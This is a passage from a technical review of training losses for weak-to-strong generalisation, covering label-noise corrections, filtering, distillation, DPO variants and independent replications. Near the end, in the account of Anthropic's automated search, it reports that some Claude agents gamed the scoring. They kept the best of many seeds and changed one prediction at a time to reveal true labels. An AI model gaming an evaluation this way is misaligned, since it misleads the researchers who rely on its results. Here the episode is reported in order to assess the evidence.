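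When a student leans only slightly towards the correct answer, "yes", and the weak label is "no", generalised cross-entropy still pushes the student towards "no". The confidence loss, which worked well on the language tasks in the same study, can push it towards "yes". Reducing a wrong label's influence may therefore not be enough for students that are right but unsure, because they also need a push away from the label.

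### Correcting for the teacher's error rates

An experimenter can use what is known about how often the teacher makes each kind of mistake, rather than guess which labels are wrong. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put these rates in a noise matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. For example, if the teacher labels 30% of true "yes" questions "no" and 10% of true "no" questions "yes", then T_yes,no is 0.3 and T_no,yes is 0.1.

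The forward correction converts the student's prediction of the true answer into a prediction of the teacher's label, then applies cross-entropy to that. The confident student gives the true answer "yes" a probability of 0.95, so it should expect the label "no" with a probability of

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.33.

The confident student's loss on that label is 1.11, compared with 3.00 under ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.09 for the confident student and from 0.55 to 0.26 for the hesitant one. A student can now assign "yes" a probability of 1 and still account for the 30% of such questions that the teacher labels "no".

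The backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. Here the corrected loss on the label "no" is

1.17 × loss on "no" − 0.17 × loss on "yes".

Averaged over the teacher's errors, the backward-corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. On a single wrong label, however, its gradient is larger than cross-entropy's (1.12 versus 0.72). The correction relies on correct labels for similar questions to offset this by the right amount, so it offers little protection against an error that the student can learn separately from those labels. Forward correction also usually did better in the experiments.

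Neither method needs true labels if the matrix can be estimated from noisy ones. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels with an ordinary loss. For each class, they find an example that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence and treat it as a perfect example. The network's probabilities for that example become one row of the matrix. They then train again with the corrected loss. Estimating the matrix this way assumes that perfect examples exist and that the network predicts the noisy labels accurately.

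The table gives accuracy in percent for labels that the researchers corrupted by class. In the film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. In the image datasets, they gave 60% of the examples in the affected classes the label of another class, usually a similar one.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Forward correction, true matrix | Forward correction, estimated matrix |
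|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, word embeddings | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| IMDb reviews, recurrent network | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| MNIST digits | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, the correction could recover the right answer even for classes in which most labels were wrong. Losses that discount improbable labels cannot do this, because they favour the majority label. Bootstrapping, which is related to the confidence loss, barely improved on cross-entropy on the same MNIST and CIFAR labels. The correction gets its extra information from the matrix, and when the researchers had to estimate the matrix, much of the benefit disappeared on MNIST and all of it disappeared on CIFAR-100.

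The gain was much smaller on real labeling mistakes. Clothing1M contains a million images with noisy labels and a smaller set with true ones. Patrini and colleagues measured the matrix with 50,000 true labels rather than estimating it from noisy ones, but forward correction still raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 true labels alone gave 75.2%.

One probable reason is that the matrix gives every example of a class the same chance of a wrong label. A weak teacher is more likely to fail on some "yes" questions than on others, and a single rate per class misses this difference. The correction should help most when the teacher is biased towards one answer overall. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes later work that lets the matrix depend on the input. This fits the problem better but requires estimating far more from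 the same labels.

Zhang and Sabuncu also point out that if a network can memorise its training labels and each class is more likely to keep its label than to receive any other, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the network copies every label. In the running example, the loss on "no" keeps falling until the student is certain of "no", as it does under cross-entropy. Even with an accurate matrix, training therefore still needs to limit how closely the student fits individual labels.

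### Keeping the labels the teacher is sure of

A calibrated teacher is more confident on some questions than on others, so a simple way to filter its labels is to discard the least confident ones. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern on the language tasks and the chess puzzles.

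The result is surprising at first because the labels were typically well calibrated, so the selected ones should have contained fewer errors. But on the language tasks, soft labels already give doubtful answers little influence early in training. Filtering therefore removes labels that were doing little harm and keeps the teacher's confident errors.

Filtering also changes the mix of training questions, because the rule keeps only 500 to 2,000 of 10,000, probably the easier ones. In separate experiments with true labels, Burns and colleagues trained models only on questions that smaller models could answer, keeping the number of examples constant. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set. On chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning,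 or slightly worse. Selecting easy examples can therefore reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. Filtering may still be worthwhile when 40% of the labels are wrong, but not when 20% are.

### Asking the teacher more than once

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, estimate a label's reliability from the consistency of the teacher's answers. They ask the teacher the same question in several forms, changing the order of the answer choices or, for mathematics problems, having GPT-4o rewrite the question. They estimate each answer's probability as the share of replies that give it. This method doesn't need the teacher's internal probabilities, so in principle it would also work with human supervisors.

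Their filtering method computes the entropy of the replies to each question and keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest entropy. A question that always gets the same answer has an entropy of 0. On all four datasets they tested, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose.

Their weighting method keeps all the data but multiplies the loss on each reply by

w = exp(s/0.2) / (sum of exp(s′/0.2) over the different answers),

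where s is the share of replies that give this answer and s′ the share for each answer in turn. Suppose the teacher in the running example says "no" in seven of ten replies. The shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.88 for "no" and 0.12 for "yes". Averaged over the ten replies, the loss is equivalent to cross-entropy on a soft label of about 0.05 for "yes", multiplied by 0.65.

The method therefore gives a doubtful question less weight, but also sharpens its label towards the teacher's most common answer. Compared with the original soft label, the gradient falls slightly for the confident student, from 0.65 to 0.58, but rises for the hesitant student, from 0.25 to 0.32. If the common answer is wrong, sharpening can therefore increase the gradient towards it despite the lower weight.

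Guo and Yang fine-tuned the students to write their answers as text. The table gives accuracy in percent for two students with Llama 2 7B as the teacher. The datasets test commonsense inference (HellaSwag), general knowledge (MMLU), moral judgement (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Student and dataset | Teacher | Naive fine-tuning | Filtering | Weighting | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
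| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 80.1 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 40.4 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 50.7 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, ETHICS | 79.0 | 73.4 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag | 80.1 | 78.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ETHICS | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
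| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Across four model pairs and four datasets, each method beat naive fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gains were largest on ETHICS, where naive students did much worse than their teachers, so part of the improvement came from the unusually weak baseline. Two of the 16 comparisons are poor tests of weak-to-strong training because the teacher was already more accurate than the strong ceiling.

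The new methods also had more training data, because each question appeared in several versions. When Guo and Yang cut the filtered set back to the original size, it still beat naive fine-tuning in 14 comparisons, so the amount of data does not explain the gain. The variety of prompts might explain it, because seeing the answer choices in different orders could discourage a student from favouring a particular position, whether or not the labels are filtered. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the filters and weights, because no student trained on all the varied prompts without them.

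These results differ from those of Burns and colleagues, who found no benefit from filtering once labels were 70% to 80% accurate. On HellaSwag, Guo and Yang's Llama 2 teacher was 80% accurate, yet filtering improved every student. Guo and Yang's rule kept half of the questions instead of a fifth or less, and their students learned from hard text labels, which omit the teacher's confidence. Both differences should make filtering more useful.

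Asking the teacher the same question repeatedly can expose only the errors it makes inconsistently. A teacher that misjudges every long prompt may give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, so its label gets an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1. A correct answer that the teacher gives in only six of ten replies gets a weight of 0.73. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their methods may be less effective when a teacher is consistently wrong.

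## Losses for free-form text and preference comparisons

When the label is a text, the student makes a separate prediction at every token. A text with the wrong answer may contain one bad step among hundreds of good tokens, whereas a wrong label on a yes/no question is entirely wrong. A correct solution may also differ from the teacher's solution in almost every word.

### One loss per token

For a prompt x and a teacher's text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, cross-entropy is the sum

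L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)).

Each term is the student's loss on one token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens, so the student never continues its own text during training.

Suppose a weak teacher solves a problem by writing "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 6 = 60", when the right answer is 62. If each number is one token, the student might give "54" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. After reading that step, it might give "60" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of only 0.05. The wrong final answer hardly affects training, because it follows correctly from the text before it. Nearly all of the training signal comes from the multiplication error, where the gradient with respect to the "54" token's logit has a size of 0.98.

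The loss also trains the student to copy the teacher's style. If the student would have phrased or laid out the solution differently, the teacher's stylistic tokens are improbable too, and training raises their probability along with that of the mistake. Cross-entropy has no term that distinguishes a wrong step from unfamiliar but harmless wording.

Soft labels could show where the teacher was unsure, but they require the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, and two models often split words into tokens differently. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) handles this by matching whole words. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in a word, then splits the product into one factor for each of the student's tokens, with lower values where the student is less confident. If the teacher gives a word a probability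 of 0.60 and the student gives its two tokens 0.9 and 0.5, the soft labels give those tokens 0.81 and 0.74, whose product is about 0.60. The rest of each soft label is a scaled copy of the student's own distribution, so the teacher contributes only its confidence in the word it wrote.

The confidence loss is harder to adapt because its threshold makes half of the hardened predictions in a batch "yes", and there is no equivalent share for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Burns and colleagues suggested the product loss for text because it needs no threshold. Cui and colleagues instead kept the self-training term and used the student's own prediction as its target.

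They tested this on slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from requests to a home assistant. The student was Llama 2 7B, and each of five teachers had about 1 billion parameters. The self-training term lowered the student's score with four of the five teachers, by 0.006 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was a teacher whose students' results had varied widely between runs without the term. On yes/no science questions, with a different student, the term helped with all five teachers.

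### Training on the student's own text

In training, the student sees only the teacher's text, but at test time it continues its own, including any early mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how an early error can then affect every later prediction. Its method trains the student on texts the student writes itself, scored with the teacher's probabilities. Researchers call this on-policy training, where "policy" means the model that generates the text.

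Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, combined on-policy training with reverse KL, applied to whole responses rather than class labels. Their loss is the average of

log [P_student(text) / P_teacher(text)]

over texts from the student. Forward KL averages over texts from the teacher, so a developer can generate these once and store them. Reverse KL needs new texts throughout training, because the student's distribution changes. An exact average would have to cover every possible text, so training relies on samples. The gradient is

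−average of Σ (R_t − 1) × gradient of log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)),

where R_t is the sum of log(teacher's probability / student's probability) from token t to the end. R_t acts as a reward. It is high if the teacher finds the rest of the text more probable than the student does, and training then makes token t more likely.

The samples can be noisy. In the running example, the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the confident student gives it 0.95, so a one-token answer is "yes" in 95% of samples. Each "yes" lowers the logit for "yes" by 0.11, and each "no" lowers it by 1.56. The average is 0.18, the same as the exact gradient of reverse KL. But in about a third of batches of 20 samples, every answer is "yes" and the estimate is only 0.11.

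Gu and colleagues also found that small students sometimes got high scores from the teacher for degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, so they mixed some of the teacher's distribution into the sampling. The reward also favoured short responses, which could lead the student to write nothing, so they normalised it by length. To reduce noise, they computed each token's immediate reward exactly by summing over the vocabulary.

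Agarwal and colleagues use a simpler loss. They treat the student's text as fixed, measure the divergence between the student's and teacher's full distributions at each token, and average the results. The gradient ignores how a change in the student would alter the texts it writes, which makes training more stable. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic problems, the student improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as it did with standard distillation methods. The best divergence depended on the task, and the main results for summarisation and arithmetic used forward KL. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the student on its own texts rather than from using reverse KL.

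Developers have since adopted the approach widely. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* also uses reverse KL at each token. However, Jin, Min and colleagues find in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL gives unstable signals where the teacher is very uncertain, which could matter for weak teachers.

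Both original studies used teachers larger than their students in their main experiments. Gu and colleagues justified reverse KL partly by the small student's limited capacity, an argument that does not apply to a strong student.

A weak teacher's scores may be wrong. Suppose the student writes "56" after "7 × 8 =" with a probability of 0.98, but the teacher gives that token only 0.20. The token's immediate reward is log(0.20/0.98), or −1.59, so the student is penalised for a correct step. With on-policy training, the student doesn't have to practise the teacher's phrasing, but it still loses reward for steps that the teacher would have been unlikely to write.

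### Weak teachers for reasoning

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation succeeds only when the teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher offers abilities that the student did not encounter in training. In a weak-to-strong test, the student could not distinguish the distributions of two same-family teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The second condition is a serious obstacle for weak-to-strong training, because the teacher usually adds little beyond indicating what the task is.

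Other work still combines on-policy distillation with weak teachers, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) raises the possibility that a student with a noisy teacher is actually improving itself.

*Allspark* (2026) changes the teacher's training instead of the student's loss. The teacher and student take turns adding passages to one chain of reasoning, and the student writes the final answer. During training, the student is a frozen copy of the teacher's initial model. Reinforcement learning rewards the teacher when the final answer is correct, so the teacher learns to write passages that help another model finish the problem. This avoids training a student to imitate flawed solutions, but the reward requires problems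 with known answers.

### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Two studies from 2025 still train on fixed texts but reduce the influence of tokens to which the student assigns low probability. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first rewrite the cross-entropy gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient over the student's own samples. A sample then gets a reward only if it matches the training text exactly, and the reward is divided by the student's probability for that text, so improbable texts get very large weights.

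Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels this weight at each token. The loss on a token is

−[u] log u,

where u is the student's probability for the token and the brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant. The gradient is the same as that of 1 − u, so the method amounts to mean absolute error on every token. For the slip "54", with a probability of 0.02, the size of the gradient falls from 0.98 to 0.02. A slip that the student finds fairly plausible, at 0.40, keeps a gradient of 0.24 instead of 0.60.

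Weighting each token separately was essential. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so weighting the loss by the whole text's probability removes almost all of the training signal. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after fine-tuning with standard cross-entropy, 15.8% with whole-text weights and 31.6% with token weights.

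Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses of the form (1 − u^r)/r on each token, which is the formula of generalised cross-entropy, but also tried exponents above 1. They found that the best loss depends on how well the model already predicts the training texts. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a training token was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of ordinary characters. The table gives scores in percent, and those for mathematics and medicine are averages over several benchmarks.

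| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Loss 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Letter puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

On mathematics, dropping tokens with a probability below 0.2 from ordinary cross-entropy worked about as well as the new loss. In a separate test, much of the harm from cross-entropy came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. On the puzzles, the model needed to learn those improbable tokens. Wu and colleagues found the same limit with factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where cross-entropy raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

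Some of the gain on mathematics may come from sharper predictions instead of better reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling at temperature 1, so a model that gives a bad token a probability of 0.05 samples it one time in 20. Absolute error pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the model samples bad tokens less often.

Neither study used weak teachers. The training texts came from standard datasets, so improbable tokens were often just unusual wording. The results therefore do not show how well these losses filter out a teacher's mistakes. These losses are most promising for tasks that the student largely knows from pretraining, which is what weak-to-strong training assumes. An experimenter can measure the student's average probability for the weak texts without true labels, but a low average could mean either that the student doesn't know the subject or that the teacher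 writes badly.

### Cross-entropy on a difference in scores

The label for a preference comparison is also a single probability. The logit is the difference between the reward model's two scores, so the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that difference is p − q, and a wrong label has the same effect as on a yes/no question.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the assistant's own probabilities to define a score for each response:

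score = β log [P_student(response) / P_reference(response)].

The reference is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, and β sets how far the student moves from it for a given score. The loss is −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response), which is cross-entropy with a hard label. A wrong comparison therefore produces the largest gradient when the student has moved furthest towards the right answer.

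DPO also makes wrong labels harder to discount early in training. The student and the reference start out identical, so every score is zero and every comparison has a probability of exactly 0.50. The student may already contain information about which response is better, but this probability does not reflect it. A robust loss that discounts labels according to that probability would therefore at first give correctly and incorrectly labeled comparisons the same weight.

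Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a small share ε of the comparisons are the wrong way round:

L = (1 − ε) × DPO loss for the given order + ε × DPO loss for the opposite order.

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a soft label of 1 − ε for the preferred response. The soft label gives the score difference a finite target (2.20 for ε = 0.1), whereas plain DPO would keep increasing it. But it does little to reduce the effect of a wrong comparison. The forward correction of Patrini and colleagues instead uses the same flip rate to convert the student's preference into a prediction of the noisy label. The table compares the gradients when the first response is wrongly labeled as better, where p is the student's probability that the second is better.

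| Loss on a wrong comparison | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 | Value of p with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Forward correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0 |

Conservative DPO mainly limits how confident the student becomes in a wrong label, while the forward correction limits the effect of a wrong label on a student that is already confident in the right answer. Both assume the same flip rate for every comparison, which does not fit a weak teacher that, for example, always prefers longer responses.

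### Learning from the change in a weak model

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, take the signal from how a weak model changed during its own preference training. They compare its probability for a response before and after that training, then teach the strong model to change in the same direction. The loss on a response is

(1/length) × [γ log(P_student / P_reference) − log(P_weak, after / P_weak, before)]².

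The theory behind DPO motivates the formula. If a model has been trained to the optimum, the log ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training equals the response's reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each prompt. The weak model's log ratio can therefore serve as a reward for the strong model. The weak model's general style affects its probabilities both before and after training, so much of that effect should cancel out in the ratio.

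The constant γ controls how much the student's response probabilities change. Suppose preference training made a response 1.65 times as probable under the weak model, which raises its log-probability by 0.5. The loss is lowest when the student's log-probability also rises by 0.5 at γ = 1, or by 5 at γ = 0.1, which makes the response about 150 times as probable. Values below 1 worked best in a dialogue experiment, but they amplify any bad changes the weak model learned as well as the good ones.

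Zhu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to train one with 7 billion parameters. They started from two versions of the larger model: a base model they fine-tuned on dialogue and Qwen's released instruction-tuned model. The table gives win rates in percent on two tests of open-ended responses, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates corrected for length.

| 7B student and test | Before preference training | DPO | Weak-to-strong method |
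|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |

The small instruction-tuned model had improved only from 2.4 to 4.0 on Arena-Hard, so the student gained far more than its teacher. Even with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that had not improved after DPO, the instruction-tuned student reached 45.0. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the student gains more than its teacher. They also found DPO hard to tune in their dialogue experiment, so part of the lead could reflect a weak DPO baseline.

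The experiment transfers a preference from a weak model to a strong one, but does not test whether the strong model corrects wrong labels. The weak model learned from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and the DPO baseline trained the strong model directly on the same data. All the models came from the Qwen2 family. A useful test would align the weak model on comparisons with known errors and measure how many of those errors the strong model repeats.

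### Several teachers at once

Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, the main method of Cui and colleagues, combines labels from several weak teachers. The student outputs a positive number a_k for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the values (2, 3) and (20, 30) both give the first class an average probability of 0.40, but (20, 30) represents much greater certainty about that probability.

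For a hard label k, the main term of the loss is

log(a₁ + a₂ + … ) − log a_k.

This equals −log of the average probability for class k, so it is ordinary cross-entropy. With soft labels from several teachers and weights that sum to 1, it becomes cross-entropy against the weighted average of their labels. If three equally weighted teachers give "yes" probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.75, the target is 0.55, which still favors "yes" because the other two teachers outweigh the first teacher's error.

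The Bayesian method adds a penalty on evidence for classes other than the label, which pushes the student towards high uncertainty when it disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong, the method penalizes evidence for the right answer. The full method also includes the self-training term of the confidence loss, which uses the student's own prediction as an extra label.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions from SciQ, with Qwen-7B as the student, and on slot filling. The table gives accuracy for SciQ and, for slot filling, an F1 score with partial credit for near matches. The individual teachers scored 0.69 to 0.73 on SciQ and 0.65 to 0.68 on slot filling. Figures for students trained on weak labels are averages of three runs.

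| Teachers and loss | SciQ | SciQ, with self-training | Slot filling | Slot filling, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, lowest to highest | 0.775–0.832 | 0.793–0.843 | 0.660–0.702 | 0.658–0.696 |
| Five teachers, cross-entropy | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Five teachers, Bayesian loss | 0.831 | 0.866 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.898 | – | 0.748 | – |

Without self-training, the Bayesian loss did no better than cross-entropy on SciQ and was ahead by only 0.002 on slot filling, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.010 to 0.014. Its advantage appeared with self-training, when the target also included the student's own predictions. On text, self-training lowered the score with cross-entropy but not with the Bayesian loss, perhaps because its penalty limited the student's confidence in its own mistakes.

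Using five teachers helped on slot filling with either loss, which suggests that much of the gain came from averaging out errors the teachers did not share. The teachers agreed with each other on only about three quarters of the SciQ test questions. Averaging would help much less if the teachers made the same errors.

Cui and colleagues then continued training the best slot-filling student with conservative DPO. The student wrote several outputs for each request, and the teachers' combined probabilities determined which was preferred and which was rejected. The average score rose from 0.721 to 0.724, and the fraction of the performance gap recovered rose from 0.67 to 0.71. All three runs improved, but the gain is small. Cui and colleagues did not compare against plain DPO, so the gain could come from training on the student's own outputs rather than from conservative DPO's assumed flip rate.

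## How the losses fare when tested side by side

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments by the researchers who proposed each loss. The few independent tests confirm that strong students usually outperform their weak teachers, and *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye et al.) reports the same on tasks closer to practical alignment. The tests give much weaker support for replacing cross-entropy.

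### Replications with open models

OpenAI's released code reruns the original classification experiments on open models. Burns and colleagues set up a full comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 and three Qwen models, with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They published charts for five datasets, which cover product reviews, preference comparisons and three kinds of question answering. According to their notes, the results are qualitatively similar to the paper's when the gap in model size is large and the results come from several random seeds. These tests show that the effect carries over to other models, but they are not an independent check because the original team ran them.

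The plotting code also summarises each loss by its median PGR over all pairs of models (up to 21 pairs for seven models). This median can hide large gains at the widest gaps between weak and strong models, where the confidence loss had helped most.

In 2024, EleutherAI ran an independent comparison with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 language datasets, most of them from the OpenAI study, and dropped four on which the teacher, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly. Students consistently outperformed their teacher on the remaining 21. The group used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, as an experimenter without true labels would have to do.

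The researchers compared cross-entropy with three modifications: the confidence loss, an entropy penalty, and a "confidence window". The window uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips examples the student is already confident about. The cutoff is the median confidence of the weak labels, so setting it doesn't require true labels.

In the running example, the true answer is "yes" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.30. The table shows the gradients for the confident and hesitant students. A positive gradient pushes the student towards "no". Both terms of the confidence and entropy losses have a weight of 0.5, and the median weak label is assumed to be as confident as this one.

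| Loss | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Confidence loss | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Confidence window | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the confidence loss pushes the hesitant student towards the right answer. The window fully protects the confident student but leaves the hesitant one with the full cross-entropy gradient.

None of the three was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The confidence loss came closest, scoring higher on 16 of the 21 datasets. One-sided tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 (paired t-test) and 0.079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test), both above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Counting only which loss scored higher on each dataset makes the result look stronger, because if the two were equally good and the datasets were independent, the confidence loss would win at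 least 16 times only about 1.3% of the time. This suggests that many of its gains over cross-entropy were small and some of its drops were larger.

These models may have been too close in ability for the confidence loss to help much. The student had 256 times as much pretraining compute as the teacher, if compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, as EleutherAI assumed for a rough comparison. The widest gap in the OpenAI study was a factor of about ten million. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the large gains at very wide gaps, but it gives little reason to expect a gain at moderate ones.

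EleutherAI also tried changing the data, with no more success. In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its training set, and a fresh copy of the student learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal representations, then either removed the 10% of examples where a classifier disagreed most with the weak label or replaced the weak labels with the classifier's predictions. Both methods did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI concluded that the ordinary procedure might already elicit nearly everything the student knew about these tasks.

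### Anthropic's automated search

Anthropic's study of April 2026 found much more room for improvement on a different task, choosing the better of two chat responses. Wen and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work:

- training on all the weak labels;
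- training only on the confident ones;
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own untrained answers;
- critic training, in which the student learns to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best result was a PGR of 0.23. The paper doesn't describe any of these baselines as changing the loss, so this result doesn't measure how well the confidence loss or a reversed divergence performs.

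The project's nine Claude agents then spent five days, or 800 combined hours, searching for better methods, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven categories, including the loss function, but most of the five methods they describe in detail change the data or the labels.

| Method | PGR | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
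| Hidden-state probe with evolutionary search | 0.93 | Weights of the examples, then the training objective |
| Estimated true labels | 0.78 | Labels |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Which half of the examples the student sees |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Order of the examples |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels |

The method that reached 0.97 is not one of these five, so the examples don't establish whether it changed the loss.

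The highest-scoring of the five abandons the weak labels partway through. It first looks for a direction in the student's internal representations that distinguishes the two responses consistently, and compares this signal with the teacher's labels to decide how often to sample each example. The student makes one pass over the resampled data, training on the teacher's soft labels. An evolutionary search then makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in directions that raise the average of

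(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|.

p is the student's probability that the response shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the two responses are swapped. If p is 0.90 and p′ is 0.30, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If p′ were 0.10, the score would rise to 0.80, because the student would then give each response the same probability in both orders. The score doesn't use labels, so a student that consistently preferred the worse response would score just as well. The earlier pass over the weak labels therefore has to teach the student to prefer the better response. The method also combines 16 separately trained students, so part of its gain may come from averaging.

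The second method in the table is a more elaborate version of the noise matrix. It estimates how likely the teacher is to mislabel each example, then starts with the untrained student's prediction and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new soft label. With the error rates from the earlier noise-matrix example, a weak label of "no" becomes a soft label of 0.86 for "yes" if the untrained student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the student gives it 0.55, the new label is 0.29, which still favours the wrong answer. The actual method lets the error rates vary between examples and updates the labels twice during training.

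Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, where they could tune the settings but not alter the method. The method that had reached a PGR of 0.97 scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the best human-tuned baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but, according to Anthropic, made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

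A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call the method in this trial the agents' most effective one. The technical account identifies it as the method that estimates true labels, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to extract clear enough preferences from the larger model, since they asked it only for a one-token choice between the responses.

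The score of 0.97 is probably also too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission returned a PGR calculated from the true labels. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label of that example. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest agents chose their methods by their scores on the test data. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

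Methods that rely on the student's own predictions may also fail under less favourable conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several techniques for steering models without reliable labels, including unsupervised elicitation, against three realistic challenges and found that none performed reliably on all three.

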